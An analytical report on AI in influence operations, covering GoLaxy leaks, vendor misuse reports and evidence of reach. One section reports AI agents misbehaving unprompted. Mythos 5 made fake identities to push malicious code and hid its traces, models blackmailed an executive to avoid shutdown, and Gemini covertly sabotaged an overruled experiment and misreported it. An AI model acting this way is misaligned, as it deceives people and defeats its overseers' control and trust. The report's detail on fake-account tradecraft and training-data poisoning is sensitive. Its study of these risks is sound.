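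Western writers tend to call this kind of influence work "cognitive warfare", a term with no settled meaning. In *Cognitive Warfare*, Valantin and Lollia (2026) describe it as going deeper than propaganda, to emotions, political judgment and even the working of the brain, a description broad enough to cover almost anything that could influence a person. A 2021 study from NATO's Innovation Hub describes techniques for exhausting people's ability to take in information, but it was exploratory and not NATO doctrine.

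In *The Mechanism of Cognitive Warfare*, Pîrlogeanu (2026) argues that cognitive warfare aims to wear down people's judgment with frequent, unpredictable threats that they can do nothing about. Gregory Eady and colleagues linked Americans' survey answers to their Twitter feeds from 2016 and found no measurable relationship between seeing posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency and people's attitudes or votes. In Pîrlogeanu's view, they measured the wrong thing. His example of exhaustion is Plauru, a Romanian village across the Danube from a Ukrainian port that Russian drones attacked in 2023. Romania denied that drones had fallen on its territory, then confirmed two days later that fragments had landed near the village.

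Like reflexive control, the theory is hard to disprove, because propaganda that doesn't change minds may have worked by exhausting people instead. Pîrlogeanu acknowledges that he inferred the stages from studies of individuals and that nobody has tested them on the populations concerned. It would also be hard to separate the effect of an information campaign in Plauru from that of explosions a few hundred metres away.

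The American plans are more concrete. Biddle (2025), in *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to “Suppress Dissenting Arguments”*, reported on a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included AI agents with specialised roles "to increase the scale of influence operations" overseas. The agents were needed, according to the document, because online discussion moves too fast for military staff to keep up. A spokesman told Biddle that the Pentagon requires human oversight and decision-making for all such systems. That will be difficult if humans are too slow, unless they approve a campaign in advance and leave the individual messages to the software.

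### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, seems to have tried to build much of what the Chinese papers describe. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*.

The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis of the company GoLaxy by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. GoLaxy's main product was meant to follow political news and moods, pick out people worth influencing, write material in different styles for them, and publish it through hundreds of fake accounts. The company claimed to have narrowed 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong to about 3,000 key people. Its Taiwan database contained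 about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every inhabitant, and files on 170 politicians. GoLaxy listed among its clients the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit that runs psychological operations against Taiwan.

Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson called AI propaganda "operational, sophisticated" in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). GoLaxy denied having a network of fake accounts or tools for profiling individuals. Goldstein told The Record that pages about GoLaxy's government relationships disappeared from its website after The New York Times asked the company for comment. This suggests that GoLaxy was hiding something, though perhaps only the identity of its customers.

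There is much less evidence that the system was working. Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four social media accounts to GoLaxy, two of them because the company's engineers had followed or befriended them. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of the Chinese industry that monitors and manipulates public opinion, concludes that fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing. Part of the leak also appears to be a pitch to senior figures at the Academy, and companies that want funding often describe plans as achievements.

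According to the documents, the main obstacle is creating fake accounts that platforms won't detect. GoLaxy's answer was to run each persona from its own device, with a stable internet address and a consistent time zone. Ohlberg notes that this makes the accounts harder to detect but also harder to multiply. AI greatly reduces the cost of producing text, but not the cost of phones and phone numbers.

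Reports differ on the American part of the leak. The Record writes that GoLaxy had files on at least 117 Republican members of Congress, while The Online Citizen describes a template covering every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. The figure of 117 people may come from misreading the number of the Congress. Either way, a file on a politician is evidence that GoLaxy was interested in that politician, not that it tried to influence them.

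GoLaxy is one of many such companies. Most of these companies' customers are Chinese local governments, courts, hospitals and universities that want warning of online criticism, and much of their software for posting comments assigns tasks to human commenters and checks their work. Ohlberg expects AI to be most useful abroad, where the industry has been short of staff who write foreign languages well.

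### The jobs that AI does

OpenAI and Anthropic ban users who misuse their models, and the companies publish reports on some of these cases. Writing is the most common task in these reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people working for Russian state media who used Claude to turn news reports and official statements into articles, captions and scripts. Editors still chose what to publish, and at least some of the material aired.

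OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute", supposedly located in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting it, but filled its website by older methods. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site named an Australian professor of food science as the author of an article on migration.

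Other users used AI for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to these reports, one province alone had 300 people working on the operations. The teams used thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics, and they ran Chinese AI models on their own computers for monitoring, translation and writing. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead without it, and about two weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign.

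Three Iranian propaganda offices used Claude for campaign plans, manuals and lists of targets. One official wrote that the job of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director", so that the message would seem to come from someone independent.

AI also writes the software that runs these operations. Anthropic linked a system for manipulating Malaysian politics to an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to build tools that targeted voters in all 222 constituencies and managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Customers could set how many artificial views a target received, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. The system could therefore report high view counts to customers even if no Malaysians had read the content.

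A few operators let the AI choose what to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that had Claude decide whether each of more than 100 accounts should like, share, answer or ignore a post. The case closest to what the Chinese researchers propose involved people linked to the People's Mojahedin, which is an exiled Iranian opposition group and not a state. They had a Claude-based agent study about 8,400 Telegram messages by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. The network also built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from nearly 52,000 archived messages. A committee still approved the network's content.

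| Operation | What the AI did | What people did | Fake accounts | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service in several countries (Anthropic, 2025) | Chose how accounts reacted to posts; wrote replies | Found clients, set political aims | Over 100 | Approached tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" (OpenAI, 2026) | Edited reports; local models monitored, translated and wrote | Planned, posted, harassed dissidents | Thousands | Under 150 of 50,000 posts drew more than 300 shares or comments |
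| Fake Russian think tank (OpenAI, 2026) | Wrote promotional posts, made logos | Built the website, copied articles | No total given | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |
| Malaysian election platform (Anthropic, 2026) | Built targeting and account software; rewrote news | Sold the service, set targets | About 1,000 | No sign of spread to real communities |
| Bangladeshi fake news (Anthropic, 2026) | Wrote 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | One person wrote the scripts and ran 29 Claude accounts | No total given | Videos on several channels; no evidence of wider reach |
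| Campaign for the United Arab Emirates (Anthropic, 2026) | Wrote briefings, fake reports and UN testimony | Chose targets, paid for the network | About 300 | Unconfirmed |

In the first row, "engaged with" is Anthropic's phrase, and it means that the operation's accounts liked or answered posts from tens of thousands of real accounts. We can't tell from this how many of those people answered back or noticed.

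Ben Nimmo, who investigates these operations for OpenAI, described its findings in October 2025 as "new tools to do the same old job", according to the television station KERO. So far the biggest change is that the job requires fewer people. One person ran the Bangladeshi operation. In surveillance, which supplies the profiles, Anthropic found that a single Chinese office with an AI assistant had replaced many teams of analysts and was producing thousands of investigations a month.

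### How many people saw it, and did it matter?

One Russian case comes close to an experiment. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by different accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but by far the most likely reason for the gap is the size of each account's existing audience, which AI could not supply.

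The Chinese teams had the same problem. In an internal report, they counted fewer than 150 posts that drew more than 300 shares or comments, out of 50,000 on Western platforms. This figure is fairly convincing because the report's writers had reason to make the work look successful. In the campaign against Takaichi, the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had no more than four views each. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so other posts may have done better before they disappeared.

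Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. The rating is a poor guide to audience size. OpenAI gave Rybar a 3, but it gave a campaign in Argentina a 4 because some regional news sites had published its articles, even though its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3 even though it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them.

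In another Russian operation, African news websites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name and no credible evidence that he existed. The operation's Facebook pages attracted very few followers, but it persuaded several editors to publish its work. In the terms of the American manuals, these editors were the targets, and they did what the influencer wanted. The Emirati campaign also aimed at a few important people. Its operator used Claude to write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, neither of whom was to mention the Emirates, but Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony reached the Council.

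Harassment may have had the strongest effects. According to the Chinese reports, some dissidents posted less or gave up altogether. Operators said they had provoked one dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. When OpenAI looked, X had restricted his account, and a search for his name brought up impostors. He was still posting under the real account in November 2025, as were two other targets. This is coercion more than persuasion, since fake accounts can make one person miserable even if nobody else reads them. It is unclear how much of this work the AI did.

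### Weak operations, or only the weak ones caught?

Almost none of this evidence is about decisions. The companies count accounts, posts and views, which at best show what people saw. Within those limits, the simplest explanation for the poor results is that the operations are weak. Two rival companies have found similar results in cases from many countries. The GoLaxy documents, which were leaked and did not come from either company's monitoring, also describe trouble with accounts and money. Eady's study found no measurable effect from a much better-known Russian campaign.

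Alternatively, the companies may be catching only the weak ones. They can see misuse of their own models but not of models that people run on their own computers. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some actors had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards got in their way. The users Anthropic catches can also be careless. The Iranian officials hid their location with special software and foreign phone numbers, then told Claude where they worked.

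Suppose 100 operations are under way, 20 of them careful and effective and 80 clumsy and ineffective. If a company catches 15 percent of the careful ones and 60 percent of the clumsy ones, it will find 3 successes and 48 failures. The success rate will seem to be about 6 percent when it is actually 20 percent. Whaley's collection of wartime deceptions probably overstates the success rate instead.

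The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have their own interests. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable it found, not typical ones, so an average case may be even weaker. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. But it also reported that most of the posts got little or no response, and this finding is more believable because a bigger threat would have made a more striking report.

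For operations aimed at the public, weakness is the better explanation. A campaign with millions of real readers would be visible to platforms, journalists and rival governments whichever model wrote it, even if they couldn't tell who was behind it.

That argument doesn't apply to private approaches to one person. Anthropic found an operator, probably working for Chinese state security, trying to recruit people in Syria to report on armed units of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from western China. The operator knew no Arabic. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect, translated the replies and acted as an expert checking whether the approach was convincing. Anthropic could see this only because the operator used Claude. If the operator had used a model on a private computer, only the operator and the people being recruited would have known about the conversations, and those people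 thought they were talking to a human.

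## Have AI agents deceived or pressured people without being told to?

People chose the aims of the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered. Several simulations and two incidents involving real people provide evidence on whether AI agents also deceive or pressure people without being told to, but they show different things. Deceiving well on instruction shows that an agent is capable of deception, while deceiving unasked when honest alternatives were available shows some inclination to deceive. An agent that thinks its surroundings are fictional may only be role-playing, but it could still deceive or pressure a real person it mistakes for a fictional character.

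### Fake supporters for a code change

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave seven models a hacking exercise: to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic confirmed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

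In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes its complaint to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair".

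The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. A member of the public had also become suspicious and examined the code in an isolated environment.

The fake supporters served the same purpose as Garbo and Brutus in 1944, whose matching reports the Germans took for independent confirmation. The agent also had a particular target and sought a particular action, as the American manuals require. But the people it was trying to fool could inspect the code themselves rather than rely on the fake accounts.

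Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. UK AISI partly blames its own test. In some runs, faulty instructions made it look to the agent as if no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But it also took unauthorised action in some runs with correct instructions. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so we can't tell from this incident how often agents would pressure people in this way.

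### Did it think the maintainer was real?

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. If it had good reason to think so, the incident was more of a misunderstanding than a deception.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for UK AISI by replaying the incident. On a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added as many as 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it about the maintainer.

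Once there were about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16 additions in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. After the researchers added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25. These counts include preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. Other models did the same less consistently, and those that stopped usually did not undo what they had already done to the maintainer.

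Here the gap between "think" and "do" appeared in the agent trying to influence someone, rather than in its target. Asking an agent whether an action is wrong is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take it.

The researchers also examined Mythos 5's stated reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds they considered clearly invalid. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers include such files. Another was that a responsible designer would never make an exercise depend on attacking a stranger, so this stranger had to be part of the exercise. As the task went on, Mythos 5 concluded more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence for this had not improved.

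Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they didn't have the training data to check. The closest parallel in the history of deception may come from the Abwehr. T. A. Robertson suspected that some of its officers preferred not to find out that their agents were working for Britain.

Role-play is therefore a weak excuse for what Mythos 5 did. The replays are fairly good evidence of an inclination, apparently to finish the task by any available means rather than to deceive for its own sake.

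### Which other models do it?

The same researchers put eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Each model started with a summary of its failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
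| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles as the reason, so it might try if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before the end of a run, but it still created a fake identity in 27 percent of its runs and influenced a human reviewer in 6 percent.

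GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). But in 89 percent of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32 percent could therefore be largely role-play, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or a better ability to recognise a test. Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its conduct in only 2 percent of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Anthropic's own audits also found signs of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026)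 notes that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. It adds that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Good behaviour in a suspected test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, as with Axelrod's asset that works only once. Training may still explain much of the improvement, but these tests can't show how much.

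### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

The other real case happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad access to tools and accounts.

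*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. He did not reverse it. The method is closer to the harassment of Chinese dissidents than to any battlefield deception.

It is less clear whether anyone told the agent to write the post. Its operator later came forward anonymously and said they had supervised the agent very little, had not told it to write the post and had not read the post before it was published. The operator also released the agent's standing instructions, which included having strong opinions and not backing down. Shambaugh thought the agent had probably acted on its own, but couldn't rule out that somebody had directed it.

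A person set up the agent, gave it a combative personality and left it running, but no outsider has confirmed that the post was the agent's own idea. The case shows that an agent can research a stranger and publish a personal attack. It is weaker evidence than the Mythos 5 incident of what agents are inclined to do on their own, because even by the operator's account, the agent's instructions encouraged a fight.

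### Threatening to expose an executive

The best-known simulations come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email account, along with a harmless business goal. From the emails, the models learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down that afternoon. Many models wrote to him threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

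In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In military terms this is coercion, close to Ionov's "power pressure", and it uses the kind of leverage that Leonenko hoped to find in a commander's biography.

Critics object that the researchers wrote the story so that blackmail was the obvious next step. The emails contained little besides the threat and the secret, and the model had few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic conceded that it had deliberately limited the options and that placing the threat and the secret side by side may have prompted the model to connect them. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the percentages about how often an agent in a real office would blackmail anyone.

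It doesn't follow that the models were only acting out a story. In a separate version, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. If recognising a fiction had caused the blackmail, the rate should have been higher in the runs it judged to be tests. However, a model's statements about what it believes are unreliable, as the Mythos 5 replays show.

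Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios. Developers can more easily train a model to behave well in a famous scenario than in one nobody has thought of, so the researchers looked for new failures. In one of their simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent. It objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to describe its own internal states, but the project leader overruled it. Gemini reasoned that open resistance would fail and that it needed to "intervene subtly". It secretly disabled the experiment, then reported that the run had completed successfully. It disclosed what it had done only when the leader asked directly whether anything was missing from its summary.

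This is deception by omission, through a channel the agent controlled. The run had completed, but the project leader depended on Gemini's report to know what had happened during it.

Gemini did something like this covertly in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, acted covertly once in 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Several of those ten stopped or altered the experiment without permission but told the team. This shows that Gemini had a more honest alternative, so its behavior is better evidence of inclination than the blackmail scenario. But the researchers were looking for failures and had refined the story partly by testing it on Gemini, so its rate isn't comparable with other models' rates. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the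 other 8, which is too few runs to tell whether the suspicion made a difference.

### Leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do, so it could bluff.

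All three models reasoned at length about what the opponent believed and how it would interpret a signal, which is at least degree 2 on Leonenko's scale of reflexion. Claude bluffed mainly when the stakes were high. Early in a crisis it nearly always did what it had announced, which gave its opponents reason to believe it. As the crisis grew more serious, its actions regularly went further than its announcements, and its opponents were slow to adjust. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a game had a deadline.

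Claude's record looks very much like conditioning, or like Axelrod's advice to save a deception until it is worth most. But Claude may not have planned the whole sequence. A player that decides each turn separately would leave the same record if it had little to lose by being honest until the stakes were high.

Threats in these games provoked escalation more often than compliance. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of games, and no model chose to give in. These results are a reason not to rely on such models for advice in a crisis, but they are poor evidence of what the models would do unprompted, because Payne gave them the role of a leader in a contest and a way to say one thing and do another. The games show that the models can deceive strategically when playing a role, and bluffing in the same game would not make a human player a dishonest person.

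### Fifteen tactics in four turns

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation in more ordinary conversations, such as advice on shopping, careers or personal troubles. The study ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn scenarios. An AI judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, including invented facts, false urgency and emotional blackmail, for a maximum total of 150.

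Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly above the other nine models. These four are generally capable models, but GPT-5.4 is equally capable and scored lower, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at manipulation.

Models tended to start by blurring the issue and agreeing with the user's mistakes, then invent facts and claim false authority, and finally encourage dependence and apply emotional pressure. Agreeing with the user's mistakes fits Magruder's principle. No model flatly denied something the user had experienced or kept defending an error after the user pointed it out.

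However, the researchers had set the models up to manipulate. They described each one as a "dialogue-guiding AI", gave it a hidden goal and a list of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention the goal. This put the model in the planner's role in reflexive control, with the research on the target's filter already done. CogManip therefore measures how readily models play that role and how they carry it out. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, it used less emotional blackmail and encouraged dependence less.

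CogManip is even weaker evidence about the effect on people, because another model, GPT-4o, played the user. The simulated user's resistance scores fell as the AI's manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. But a strong correlation was likely from the start, because the researchers had told the simulated user that it had a 30 to 60 percent chance of wavering whenever the AI hit one of its weaknesses, and the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance. Human annotators agreed only moderately with the judge about how manipulative a conversation was, with a correlation of 0.46. The persuasion experiments with real people are a much better guide to how much a conversation can influence someone.

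## Which military methods could AI agents use at scale?

AI agents can write, translate and impersonate people at very little cost. They help much less with controlling what the target sees and learning how the target has reacted, which deceivers have also needed to do. The methods that rely mainly on words are therefore the easiest to use at scale.

*Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of AI debaters, estimates that debating everyone in an American town of 50,000 would cost around $50, or a tenth of a cent per person, if they could all be reached online.

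Getting people to talk to a chatbot costs far more than generating its messages. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 on chatbots for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 by ordinary methods. In their first experiment, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, equivalent to persuading roughly one person in eight. At a tenth of a cent per conversation, generating the text needed to persuade one voter would cost less than a cent, and nearly all the rest of the money would go on getting people to talk. Chen and colleagues still thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. An advert seen by 8,253 people led to only 73 conversations with the chatbot.

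| Method | What it has required | What agents make cheaper | What they don't | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing a preconception | Knowledge of what the target believes; one channel it trusts | Finding out what thousands of people believe and writing to suit each | Learning what a secretive commander believes | Good that targets accept what they expect; weak that this changes their decisions |
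| Conditioning | Real, repeated activity; patience; secrecy about the last repetition | Months of harmless behaviour by many accounts or agents | Exercises with real troops, ships and aircraft | Good from war; for AI, only simulated crises |
| Overload | Enough messages to swamp the target's staff; little knowledge, feedback or secrecy | Nearly everything | Getting past spam filters and limits on accounts | Some from online harassment; none on military decisions |
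| Misdirection through several channels | Control of most channels, a central staff, detailed knowledge, feedback, strict secrecy | Seemingly separate witnesses who tell a consistent story | Silencing other channels; seeing the target's private reactions | Fairly good for Fortitude; one known attempt by an agent, which failed |
| Pressure | A threat the target believes; knowledge of what it fears | Searching for weaknesses; harassing someone around the clock | The power to carry out a serious threat | Moderate for harassment; blackmail by agents only in simulations |
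| Provocation through a third party | Knowledge of how two parties see each other; secrecy about who is behind it | Posing as either side | Predicting what an angry party will do | Weak: operators say they provoked a dissident, then reported him to X |
| Shortening decision time | A surprise attack, or a deadline the target believes | Sending many false reports at a critical moment | Creating a real emergency | Weak: AI models escalated under deadlines in games without human players |

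### The easiest and hardest methods to scale

Overload scales best because it can work even if nobody believes the messages. The sender needs to know little about the target, but the target must be one that can't easily ignore what arrives, such as a court, an election office or a platform's complaints department. A general's staff can ignore public messages. The Chinese operators who said they had filed thousands of complaints with X about one dissident were exploiting the platform's need to deal with complaints.

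Reinforcing preconceptions also scales well, since an AI can quickly find out what each person thinks and agree with it. This can happen even when nobody intends to deceive. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots; it’s worse human judgement* (2026) describes a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. An attacker can still benefit from encouraging people who already agree if the aim is to get them to act, as in the petition experiments.

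Conditioning takes much more effort for some attackers than for others. An army that wants its neighbour to get used to military exercises has to move real troops, while a network of accounts or an AI agent inside a company can behave harmlessly for a year with little effort.

Misdirecting a government through several channels is the hardest method to scale. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in January 2025. The call needed only a person and a radio, and it was worth making because the Ukrainian side knew Russian forces were listening. AI could produce a thousand such calls in any voice, but the sender would still have to know which frequencies the enemy monitored and trusted, and a single drone overhead might show the story was false.

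Agents may take over more of the staff work. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), simulated agents on a social network coordinated without human direction in ways typical of influence campaigns. Keeping stories consistent, which was the London Controlling Section's job in 1944, might therefore need very few people.

The amount of supervision agents need is changing quickly. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents in February 2026 and found that the agents rarely acted on their own initiative, even when told to. It took days to get an agent to check email and reply where appropriate, because at first it kept answering the same messages. Five months later, Mythos 5 conducted a long campaign against a software project that nobody had told it to attack.

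### Three hundred attempts

An attacker who can make many attempts doesn't need a high success rate. Suppose that agents write to 300 employees, and each message has a 1 percent chance of getting what the attacker wants. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95 \text{ percent}$$

Suppose each message has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm that stops the rest. The first message to do either is as likely to raise the alarm as to succeed, so the chance of a success before the alarm is about half, and sending more messages hardly increases it. If an alarm is five times as likely as a success, the chance falls to about one in six.

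These results assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the others. A 1 percent success rate could mean that one employee in a hundred is careless, in which case 300 messages will probably reach at least one careless employee. But it could also mean that the story has a 1 percent chance of being convincing at all, in which case the messages would usually all fail together, and sending 300 would be no better than sending one. Copies of a single AI model are more likely to fail together than 300 human tricksters, because they make similar mistakes and leave similar traces.

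Repeated attempts on the same person aren't independent either, since he may remember the earlier ones. Alarms can also be less effective than assumed in the calculation. If the 300 employees each work for a different company, a warning at one may never reach the others.

The calculation also assumes that one success is enough. That is reasonable for an attacker who needs one password or one maintainer's approval for a software change, but not for someone trying to change an election result or deceive a commander whose staff compare reports.

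### Propaganda written for chatbots

An attacker does not need to find an audience if it can influence a machine that people already consult. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed in February 2024. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers removed these sites from its training data, reports that the network has over 190 sites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

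The sites have few human readers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network appeared to target chatbots. Researchers call this "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false stories so that AI models absorb them in training or find them when they search.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each, in Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. About 30 others mentioned a Pravda site without using it as support, though about a third of those presented the site as one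 side of "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when a question closely matched a story that reputable outlets had not covered. They attribute these citations to such gaps in coverage, or "data voids", rather than to grooming.

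The two explanations are compatible. A propagandist who wants a chatbot to repeat a story should choose a subject nobody else has written about. In terms of Jones's lemma, that leaves the chatbot with no channel outside the propagandist's control. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may already target these gaps in coverage. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes how a false story can spread through fringe websites until AI systems pick it up and reinforce it.

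Alyukov and colleagues' evidence is the stronger of the two, and it suggests that chatbots usually resist well-known falsehoods. Both groups chose questions about known disinformation, so neither figure measures how often ordinary users see false claims. Neither group followed the people who might have read the answers, so the dispute is only about the first step of "see, think, do".

AI systems that gather sources for their users have the same weakness. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) makes this argument about posts by members of the public. The weakness may matter more in these systems because someone who reads a finished report is less likely to check where each claim came from.

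Agents that act for people can also be direct targets, and someone who can fool an agent may not need to fool its owner. Shapira and colleagues invited twenty researchers to try to mislead their six agents for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or accepted false identities. One disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret. The researchers had ignored the software's security advice and were looking for failures, so the study shows that these failures are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

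### Officers who rely on AI advice

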